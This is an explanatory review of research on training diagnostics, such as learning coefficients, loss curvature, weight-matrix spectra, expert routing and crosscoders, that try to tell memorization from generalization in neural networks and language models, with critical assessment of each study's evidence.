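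Their second model, with about 50,000 weights, shows why a falling LLC isn't a sign of generalization. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input. By step 1,000 it had learned to answer close to zero every time, which is the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it could use the examples. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. The estimated LLC fell substantially during that period, so by this measure the model became simpler as it became more brittle. Hoogland and colleagues think the fall is partly due to weights in the model's normalization layers, which rescale its representations. Many of these weights shrank to zero, and the output then stopped depending on many other weights.

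Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the LLC to memorization more directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers on the same kind of task but varied the number of hidden rules in the training data. With an intermediate number, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, and later moved to a solution specialized to the rules in their training data. The researchers explain this with the free energy formula. The specialized solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so the transformers should move to it only later. Their LLC estimates supported this account. The LLC does distinguish a general solution from one that memorizes here, but the researchers knew both solutions in advance and could recognize each from the model's answers, so they didn't need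 the LLC to know which one the model was using.

A single number for the whole network can also hide changes in its parts. George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced a refined LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. It varies only one component, such as an attention head, and can measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. In a two-layer model like the one above, the refined LLC curves showed heads taking on different roles during training. But someone has to guess which kind of text will be informative, which brings back part of the problem the LLC was supposed to avoid.

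Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet shown the LLC predicting a transition. Hoogland and colleagues identify stages by plateaus in the curve, which also makes prediction difficult because a plateau is recognizable only once the curve has started moving again. Estimates for larger models are also hard to check, since pretrained language models have no independently identified mechanism to compare them against (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*).

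### Sharp examples, flat averages

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Many studies have found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can make the model forget it. But when Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) averaged curvature over a large amount of text in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they found that memorization occupies directions of low curvature.

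Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 examples, each using its own direction in the weights, and all 1,000 also share one direction. Each example's loss has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and 5 along the shared one, so for any single example the memorizing direction is much sharper. When the loss is averaged over all 1,000 examples, each memorizing direction has a curvature of only 0.1, because the other 999 examples don't use it, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 5. The average therefore ranks directions largely by how many examples depend on them.

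Merullo and colleagues estimated this average for OLMo-2 7B, using about 20 million tokens of text. Calculating every curvature in a model this size is impossible, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC only requires measuring how the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output vary. A direction gets a high curvature if the text often activates it and the model's predictions are sensitive to the result. The method requires no labels because it draws the "correct" next tokens from the model's own predictions.

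They then compared passages that the model could recite with ordinary text. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to the memorized passages. The most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

To test whether recitation depends on the flat directions, they removed them from three later layers, keeping the most curved ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature. The model had recited 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly, and now recited 3.4%. On famous quotations, its score fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns which weights to switch off from examples of text to forget, did almost as well on the passages, at 6.0%, but left 60.0% of the quotations intact. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different kinds of task:

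| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The damage to arithmetic could be quite specific. One problem was to find the total number of sheep in three cities, where the first has 20, the second has four times as many as the first, and the third has twice as many as the second. The edited model wrote out the original model's reasoning word for word, but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. In factual recall, the edited model's accuracy on rarely mentioned relations, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%, while its accuracy on some common ones hardly changed.

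Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely needs for other text. Their method can't distinguish these, because both would occupy flat directions. This seriously limits its use for detecting memorization, since a network that had learned a real procedure for addition but rarely needed it could look like one that had stored a table.

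The result was clearer for an image classifier, because the researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels and so knew which answers it had memorized. Removing the flat directions from its first and last layers cut the share of those random labels that it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 66.5% on the true labels of the same images, and from 67.0% to 71.7% on held-out images. As in many of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks, more accurate answers could be recovered from a model that had memorized wrong ones.

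Curvature was not clearly better than a simpler ranking by size for removing memorized text from the 7B model. Keeping only the largest components of certain weight matrices, which requires no text, left the model reciting 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, and harmed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the curvature method did. In a smaller version of the model, the curvature method removed more of the quotations. The model still recited 27.7% of them, compared with 39.6% after the simpler method.

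All these experiments used finished models. Repeating the measurement on checkpoints would show when the two kinds of text begin to activate different directions, but Merullo and colleagues did not try this. They needed known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit, but not to rank the directions within a layer.

### When the order of two updates matters

Xu used curvature during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, takes two small batches of training data, *A* and *B*, and updates a copy of the network on *A* and then *B*. Another copy gets the same updates in the opposite order. On an even slope, the two copies end up in the same place. On curved ground, the first update can change the slope for the next one, so the copies end up apart. The "commutator defect" measures the distance between them:

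*D* = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η*g*_A‖ · ‖η*g*_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. The measure uses only training data, which is an advantage over ILDR and held-out loss. One measurement takes four gradient calculations, and Xu repeats it several times with different batches and takes the median.

The alarm goes off when the defect is more than ten times its early value and above 20. In 12 runs of modular arithmetic that grokked, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%. On two other operations, including *a*³ + *ab*, the networks never generalized, but the defect rose to 30–50 times its early value. It rose at least 513-fold in the networks that grokked, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards. Xu acknowledges that their curves overlap early on, when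 a warning would be useful.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, extends the test to two other tasks. In one, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the other, it counts the open brackets at each point in a string. The alarm came before generalization in nearly every run that grokked, though one run on the commands generalized without an alarm. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, but this means that none of them generalized, not that the alarm never went off in them.

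Xu emphasizes that in the slowest runs the alarm came within the first 5% of training, leaving at least 95% as warning. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an alarm that always comes early automatically has a longer lead in slower runs. On the bracket task with a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm went off at step 200 with all three seeds, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm gave no information about when they would generalize.

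Xu also fits a formula in which the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grok, and suggests using it to predict when generalization will follow. But the formula takes the time to grok as its input, which is what a developer would want to predict.

The early rise may have a simpler cause. For small steps, the distance between the two copies is proportional to the size of the gradients multiplied by the curvature. The formula divides this distance by the product of the two gradients' sizes, so if the gradients halve and the curvature stays the same, the defect doubles. Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data, so part of the rise could come from memorization itself. Sivasankar had the same problem with synchronization. Plotting the size of the gradients alongside the defect would help to show how much of the rise comes from shrinking gradients.

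Interventions gave mixed results. In modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction that separates the two copies, but all 27 networks generalized at about the usual time. A single such push halved the time to generalize on the bracket task but prevented generalization within the training budget on the command task. On all three tasks, grokking was delayed or prevented when Xu restricted the updates to the main directions in which the weights had previously moved. In modular arithmetic, however, fully restricting the updates to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, and the choice of directions mattered only when the restriction was partial. The curvature signal is therefore not a general cause of grokking, even if the network needs freedom to move outside those main directions.

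### Reading the weight matrices alone

WeightWatcher, a tool developed by Charles Martin, uses neither training nor test data. For each layer's weight matrix *W*, it calculates the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, where *N* is the number of rows. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds to one pattern in its input. The eigenvalues of a random matrix stay within a predictable range, but in a trained layer a few are usually much larger than the rest.

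The tool produces two signals. Its α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare, by fitting their density to

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

where λ is now an eigenvalue, not the LLC. A low α means that the layer has many very strong patterns. According to the theory behind the tool, values above 5 or 6 indicate a nearly random layer, 2 is ideal, and values below 2 indicate overfitting.

To find the other signal, the tool shuffles all the entries of the matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues should then fall within the range expected for a random matrix, and any that remain far above it count as "correlation traps". Shuffling doesn't change the values of the entries, so traps can come only from those values, for instance from a few weights that have grown extremely large.

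Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, used these signals on networks that they kept training long after grokking. They trained a simple network without weight decay to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its held-out accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50% by 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer for addition modulo 113 also lost accuracy, from 97% to 68% on average. Prakash and Martin call this collapse "anti-grokking". The final accuracies are still well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and less than 1% for the addition, although they describe the collapse as a return to chance.

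This is not the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted, because the digits network kept the same images and had no weight decay. The table shows both signals at the end of each phase for the digits, and averaged over layers for the addition:

| Network | Signal | Before generalizing | At best accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
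| Digits, with weight decay | Traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Digits | Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition | Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Addition | Average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The traps are a more consistent signal than α, since they appeared in both networks only in the last phase. But they also appeared in the digits network with weight decay, where held-out accuracy dropped only slightly. A developer who treated them as proof of a collapse would have stopped a network that still worked well. α moved in opposite directions in the two networks. After the addition network collapsed, α was almost back to its value before generalization, so α alone couldn't have distinguished a network that had not yet learned to add from one that was losing the ability.

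Prakash and Martin compared their signals with four others on the digits: the weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights (how their sizes are distributed) and the change in the network's output when 10% of its weights are set to zero. The last three followed the earlier phases to some extent, but none clearly marked the collapse. The share of inactive neurons, for example, mostly rose both before and after the peak in accuracy. The weight norm may be more useful than this comparison suggests, because in a version of the experiment with smaller starting weights it rose from 16.8 to 27.6 on average during the collapse.

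They prove that a single large enough weight can produce a trap. In the digits network, the most extreme weight in the first layer reached −14.78 after the collapse, far outside its earlier range. Checking for such weights takes a single pass through the matrix and might detect the same problem, but they did not compare the traps with the size of the largest weight.

Some evidence suggests that the collapsed digits network was memorizing. At peak accuracy, its first layer responded most strongly to a smooth ring. After the collapse, it responded most strongly to a pattern that looked like the digit 8. The addition network is harder to interpret. The same three frequencies stood out in its input and output weights in every phase, so the collapsed network had not simply replaced the rotation algorithm with a table. But the frequencies had become much weaker. The strongest accounted for about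 44% of the variation in the input weights at peak accuracy and only about 4% after the collapse. Prakash and Martin describe this as forgetting.

The evidence that these signals give advance warning of the collapse is thin. Prakash and Martin report that traps appear as the collapse begins, and that α falls below 2 in the digits network just after accuracy has dropped significantly, but they don't calculate a lead time for either. The signals would be more useful to someone who has only a model's weights, since anyone with held-out data would see the collapse directly. Prakash and Martin also found an unusual number of layers with α below 2 in two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but they did not test whether those layers make the models worse.

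### An alarm without a name

A developer can calculate the LLC, the commutator defect or the number of traps without guessing what a network will learn, but explaining a change in one of them requires a guess about what the network has learned. Hoogland and colleagues could say what happened between steps 6,500 and 17,000 only because earlier research had described induction circuits and supplied tests for them. In the last stage of each model, where no test found anything, they couldn't say whether the network had changed in some unfamiliar way or hardly at all. A developer could use a change in one of these measures to decide which checkpoints to keep and examine. To find out whether the network has begun to memorize, they would still have to choose a property and probe for it, or test the network on new inputs.

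## Does any of this work on language models?

Grokking experiments train a network on the same few thousand examples for thousands of passes, while a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text about once. Nearly every batch is new, so apart from duplicates, the training loss already measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The gap between training and held-out accuracy that defines grokking therefore has little chance to appear. Fine-tuning is closer to the grokking experiments, because developers often repeat a small set of examples several times.

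A language model also learns many skills at once, and they form at different times, so one curve for the whole model can hide a change in any of them. Held-out loss can mislead too, because it can rise while the model gets better at the task. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, for ten passes over a set of programming problems. Its perplexity on held-out reference solutions rose from 1.66 to 4.08. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so the model had become worse at predicting those solutions. But the share of test problems it solved rose from 37.8% to 50.6%.

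### Routes through a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, used these routes to look for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They expected that a model that generalizes would process related inputs in similar ways. Routes make this easy to check because each one is a list of experts.

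They tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints, up to step 1.1 million, in four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. For each domain, they tracked the loss on 10,000 training texts. They also measured accuracy on a benchmark after lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions.

Their first measure is the distance between the routes of two texts. In each layer, they list the most heavily used experts until these account for 70% of the router's weight, then join the lists from all layers. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into the other's. For example, the routes 3–5–9 and 3–7–9 have a distance of 1. The second measure, consistency, compares the experts that a single text uses in neighbouring layers.

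After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the distance between their routes usually kept falling and their consistency kept rising. The table shows how each measure correlated with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints. The first number is the ordinary correlation, and the second is the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
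|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.947 / −0.949 | −0.929 / −0.928 | −0.982 / −0.975 | −0.925 / −0.949 |
| Consistency along a route | 0.925 / 0.949 | 0.979 / 0.986 | 0.980 / 0.975 | 0.992 / 0.949 |
| Training loss | −0.044 / −0.211 | −0.068 / −0.205 | 0.643 / 0.410 | 0.794 / 0.949 |
| Validation loss | 0.480 / −0.105 | 0.547 / 0.872 | −0.575 / −0.462 | −0.334 / −0.316 |

Li and colleagues conclude that routes track a transition from memorization to generalization, with almost no extra computation and without a test set. The correlations support a much weaker conclusion, even though they look impressive.

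One problem is that a text can count as "memorized" here even if the model can't recite it. A text counts from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold, if the loss then stays below it and within 0.05 of its final value. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds so that 20–25% of the texts would qualify before the last checkpoint. For chemistry, they tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2. At a loss of 2, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average, far too low for it to recite the text.

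The loss on a text can even settle before the model has trained on it. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of the study, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) acknowledge this and accept that it might have counted as generalization in earlier work. By Feldman's definition, such a text would have a memorization score of 0 at that point, because the model does equally well without having trained on it.

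The evidence for a delay is also weaker than it looks in the plots. For mathematics, Li and colleagues matched groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions, and found that accuracy jumped 120,000 to 485,000 steps after the loss levelled off. But they had grouped the texts by when their loss levelled off, and the questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct. This grouping guaranteed a plateau and a jump at those times. It did not determine which would come first in a matched pair, and the plots show that order for only four pairs.

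### How many checkpoints are behind the correlations?

Li and colleagues sampled ten checkpoints but calculated the correlations only from those after accuracy had begun a sustained rise. They don't give the number, but the rank correlations offer a clue. Suppose there were four checkpoints, the measure rose at each one, and accuracy also rose except for one tie. The ranks would be 1, 2, 3, 4 for the measure and 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 for accuracy. After subtracting the average rank of 2.5 from each, the products of the paired ranks add up to 4.5, and the squares add up to 5 and 4.5. The rank correlation is then

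ρ = 4.5 / √(5 × 4.5) = 4.5 / √22.5 = 0.9487

Li and colleagues give this value, apart from the sign, for both measures in mathematics and chemistry. Five checkpoints with two tied pairs would also give it. The commonsense value, 0.9747, fits five checkpoints with one tie. The two code values, 0.9856 and 0.9276, fit six with one tie. The rank correlations for loss on code fit five checkpoints instead of six, so the comparison between routes and loss may not use the same checkpoints.

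With four checkpoints and one tie, the highest possible rank correlation is 0.9487, but a measure that moved at random would reach it one time in twelve. A bigger concern is that Li and colleagues kept only the checkpoints at which accuracy was rising, so anything else that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps, will correlate strongly with accuracy. In chemistry, training loss also reached 0.9487, with higher loss going with higher accuracy, the opposite of what would be expected.

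In the study's appendix, the distance between mathematics texts and code texts didn't fall steadily, so an overall change in routing doesn't explain why texts within a domain became more alike. How evenly the router spread its weight over the experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The same trends appeared in a second model with 55 million weights. These checks make it more believable that routing within a topic becomes more similar, but they don't support the claim that this similarity predicts accuracy. For the small model, Li and colleagues report evaluating ten checkpoints, but every rank correlation is a multiple of 0.1, which fits five checkpoints without ties.

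They also prove that simpler routing improves an error bound for a one-layer model. The proof assumes a fixed router, so it can't explain why routes change during training.

The method has further problems as a live monitor. The rule for choosing memorized texts uses their loss at the end of training, so nobody could apply it during a run. The distance between routes starts low, when the router sends most inputs the same way, then rises before it falls, so a low reading could come from an early checkpoint or a late one. It is also unclear whether a higher consistency value means smoother or more erratic routing. The printed formula implies more erratic, but Li and colleagues interpret the rise during training as smoother routing.

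### Right answers before copying

A trend within one run is less of a problem when a study compares many runs that end with different accuracies. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) compares 52 fine-tuning runs of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The runs used either school-level word problems (GSM8K) or competition problems (MATH), with different learning rates, numbers of passes and amounts of data. The paper's measure doesn't use the model's internal representations.

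Each training problem comes with one worked solution, but there are usually other valid ways to reach the answer. If a model gets the right answer in its own words, it has probably learned something about solving such problems. If it gets the answer right only once it can reproduce the worked solution, it may have learned nothing but that text. Kang and colleagues therefore measure the best accuracy a model achieves on a training problem before it starts to copy:

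*A*_pre(*m*) = min { max over *k* ≤ *m* of *A*(*k*) · 1[*P*(*k*) > *p*], *A*(*m*) }

where *A*(*k*) is the share of sampled answers that are correct after pass *k*, and *P*(*k*) is the perplexity of the worked solution. The bracket equals 1 while perplexity is above the threshold *p* and 0 once it has fallen to *p* or below. The outer minimum lowers the score if the model later gets worse at the problem.

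Suppose the threshold is 1.2. Over three passes, accuracy on one problem goes from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1, while perplexity goes from 2.5 to 1.8 to 1.05. The last pass doesn't count because the model is copying by then, so the score is 0.7. If accuracy had gone from 0 to 0.1 to 1, the score would be 0.1, although the model ends up perfect on both problems. (The sentence that defines a memorized example has the inequality reversed, with high perplexity counting as memorized, but the formula and the rest of the study require low perplexity.)

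The average of this score over the training problems was close to the model's accuracy on test problems at the same checkpoint. It accounted for 94% and 95% of the variation in Llama's test accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and 97% and 88% in Gemma's. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several runs reached nearly 100% on the training problems but had very different test accuracies.

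Kang and colleagues chose the threshold by trying many values and keeping the one that best predicted test accuracy. This could overfit, but they found that a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on other runs, and one chosen on half of the test problems worked on the other half. Each combination of model and dataset needs its own threshold, though, so a developer has to measure test accuracy on at least one run before using the score on others.

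In the GSM8K runs with Llama, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test accuracy. This output-based score tracked the gap more closely than two measures taken from inside the network, the variance of the gradients (−0.72) and the distance of the weights from their starting values (0.59). A method based on the model's confidence had a correlation of −0.04, but that comparison is less fair because the method was meant for unlabelled new data and Kang and colleagues applied it to the training problems.

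Unlike a test score, this measure also picks out individual examples. Kang and colleagues took models that answered nearly all their training problems correctly and made them begin their solutions with "First" or "We know that". Accuracy fell much further on problems that scored low on this measure, so their success on those problems was brittle. Kang and colleagues then had GPT rephrase the problems that scored below 0.75 and added the new versions to the training set. Selecting problems this way took half as much data as random selection to reach a given test accuracy on GSM8K, and two-thirds as much on the easier MATH problems.

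The measure works only if a model can answer correctly without copying. It would be useless for the network that adds two numbers, because the only correct output for 37 + 48 is 85. The measure also predicts accuracy at the current checkpoint, not a later one.

Ruan and colleagues then compared an early and a late checkpoint of one fine-tuning run. After three passes through the training data, Llama 3.1 8B solved 75.6% of the GSM8K test problems. After ten, it solved 76.4%, but its perplexity on the reference solutions was 4.5 times as high. The later checkpoint did worse on unfamiliar material, averaging 58.1% on six other sets of problems, compared with 60.2% for the earlier one. When the researchers added a harmless opening phrase to each GSM8K problem, the later checkpoint averaged 72.4% and the earlier one 74.1%.

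These losses are small and come from a single pair of checkpoints. Almost half of the drop on the six other sets came from one set, and the later checkpoint did better on another. Still, the comparison suggests that developers who choose between checkpoints by test accuracy alone may pick the more brittle one. In this case, a rise in held-out perplexity was a better warning than accuracy, and measuring it doesn't require a probe.

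### Dating when a feature starts to matter

Neither of these studies shows what changed inside the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare checkpoints whose representations have changed. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one set of features for several checkpoints.

They run the same text through each checkpoint. The crosscoder turns all the resulting representations into a single list of feature strengths, *f*, and then has to reconstruct each checkpoint's representation from it:

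*x̂*(*c*) = *W*(*c*)*f* + *b*(*c*)

where *x̂*(*c*) is the reconstruction for checkpoint *c*. Each checkpoint has its own weights *W*(*c*) and *b*(*c*), so a feature can keep its identity while its direction changes. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any given token, which makes them easier to interpret.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three open models, each with about a billion weights. To see whether a model uses a feature, they estimated how much its preference for a grammatical verb over an ungrammatical one would fall if they set that feature to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. If a feature had effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 at three checkpoints, its shares would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are some of the shares they found in Pythia, after 1 billion, 4 billion and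 286 billion tokens of training:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word pieces mattered most early on, and features for whole grammatical categories became important later. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced some features for a single language. Pythia's accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens, so its grammatical features kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson's noise test also found changes during a plateau in OLMo-2, but the crosscoder shows more clearly what is changing.

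This isn't clear evidence of a move from memorization to rules, because a feature for "-ans" isn't a stored training example, and Bayazit and colleagues did not test whether the later features worked better on unfamiliar sentences. The shares also don't distinguish features that help the right answer from features that harm it. The feature for "man" seems to matter, stop mattering and then matter again. This could be a real change, or the crosscoder could have assigned the same word to another feature at the middle checkpoint.

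The dates are also approximate, since each comparison covers two or three checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues chose those checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in representations over the whole run, so the method explains known changes rather than predicting new ones. They labelled the features by hand and estimated the effects from gradients, and they acknowledge that this can't guarantee that the features cause the behaviour. Training a crosscoder for three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one GPU.

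### Arithmetic without a table or an algorithm

The small networks learned one neat algorithm for modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a messier method in ordinary language models. They studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed.

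About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it is even. No single rule is enough to find an answer such as 158, but 158 fits many of them, and their small contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

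They tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, which is probably why removing one doesn't cause complete failure.

This way of doing arithmetic is neither a table of memorized answers nor a general procedure for subtraction. Each rule covers many sums, including ones the model may never have seen, but the rules fail on some problems. Counterfactual memorization could be close to zero for most sums even though the model has no reliable method. A probe wouldn't distinguish these rules from a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the correct answer from layer 16 onward, and it could presumably have done so just as well if the model had subtracted column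 by column.

They also tracked the rules during the training of Pythia-6.9B, checking every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. At earlier checkpoints, the neurons that kept their rules until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, so the model doesn't seem to have used a different method earlier and then replaced it.

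That is unlike grokking, but step 23,000 was the first of these checkpoints with good arithmetic, so the model could have memorized briefly before then. All four models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

Llama's errors are another reason to be cautious about judging a model by its internal parts. More rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems to which few of its rules applied. On average, though, the neurons that applied supported the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

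### Abilities that come and go

A language model can lose something it learned earlier in training, which a diagnostic that gives only one date for learning would miss. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a language model with 11.5 million weights on simple stories and tested it repeatedly during training. Most of its word associations formed reliably across five runs. But in every run, scores on three of eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell. Accuracy at ending sentences dropped from 74% to 24%, and accuracy at ordering adjectives dropped from 89% to 64%.

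In two more runs, Li and Sreedhar traced the loss of sentence endings to the first three blocks of the network and, in each run, to one attention head. The head differed between the runs, so a probe tied to one head wouldn't have worked on both. Some of the heads they examined hurt performance on one test but improved it on another, which suggests that training had changed their function and not simply damaged them. The scores may have fallen partly because the model was getting better at something else.

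In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with about 1,500 weights solved all four held-out problems, while three larger ones failed on them. One of the larger models got a couple of the held-out additions right early in training but lost this ability after about 5,000 steps.

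The study is too small to support the general conclusion that larger models think less. It has only four held-out problems, and Barron and White report each model's best score from any point in training, using a test that includes those problems. The smallest model also got none of the additions right when the numbers went up to 19, so it had filled in four missing entries in an addition table without learning how to add.

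A model can also lose a learned behavior while its score on a weak benchmark improves. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, examined 38 checkpoints of a Spanish-language security model with 1.1 billion weights. The model was supposed to make tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. During a phase of training on mostly web text, its probability of starting a tool call fell by a factor of nearly a million in 12,000 steps. On a benchmark that only looked for keywords, the best score came from a checkpoint where this probability was close to its lowest. Measuring this one output probability was enough to find the problem.

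Much larger models can change more erratically during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3, a family of open models, on simple problems in which following a pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the model sees three solved problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then must solve 68 − 60. If it continues the pattern, it answers 4 instead of 8. The version with 32 billion weights got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

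The model's loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout. Other abilities fluctuated similarly. Given about 100 facts about a historical figure, the model could name him around 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about him varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so scoring answers only as right or wrong didn't cause them. One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a large learning rate, so each checkpoint was stable in that sense. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow procedures compete for limited room in the model, and that the most recent training data may determine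 which kind dominates.

They inferred this from the model's answers, so it isn't clear what happened to the general procedure at 2.19 trillion tokens. It might have disappeared and formed again, or it might have kept running while a shallow pattern overrode it, as in the small models that Du and colleagues trained on wrong sums. Measuring the model's internals could distinguish these cases, which would matter to a developer because an overridden procedure may be easier to recover than one that has disappeared.

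The swings also make widely spaced checkpoints risky. Li and colleagues had one checkpoint for roughly every 120,000 steps of OLMoE's training, far too few to notice an ability that disappears and returns. Even the order in which abilities seem to form could depend on which checkpoints were saved.

Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a checkpoint that did consistently well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second 29.8%. After general training, the first was also better at resisting attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue, scoring 53% against 21%. The chosen checkpoint also beat the final one from pretraining. These results cover only a few checkpoints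 of one model, but they show that a test that takes little compute during training can help developers choose which checkpoint to train further. The test uses the model's answers, not its representations.

All of these studies used open models or models the researchers trained themselves. None of them reports using its measure during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, or on a frontier developer's training run. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* did apply probes during reinforcement learning, but not to look for memorization. Kang and colleagues' score wouldn't apply directly, because it depends on a worked solution that the model could copy, and reinforcement learning often provides only a reward.

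## How could anyone show that such a diagnostic works?

Researchers often test a diagnostic on the same few runs that gave them the idea for it, so good results there are weak evidence that it will work on other runs. A convincing case needs increasingly hard tests, from models whose solution researchers already know to new networks on new tasks. A diagnostic can pass the easy tests and still be useless in practice, so it helps to decide before each test what result would count as failure.

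### Models with known answers

The easiest test uses models for which researchers already know what was memorized. They can train one network on random labels and another on a task with a known algorithm, such as modular addition. The diagnostic fails if it gives similar readings for both. Passing this test is not enough, though. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that random labels change the data artificially, so a measure that works on such networks may not work on typical ones.

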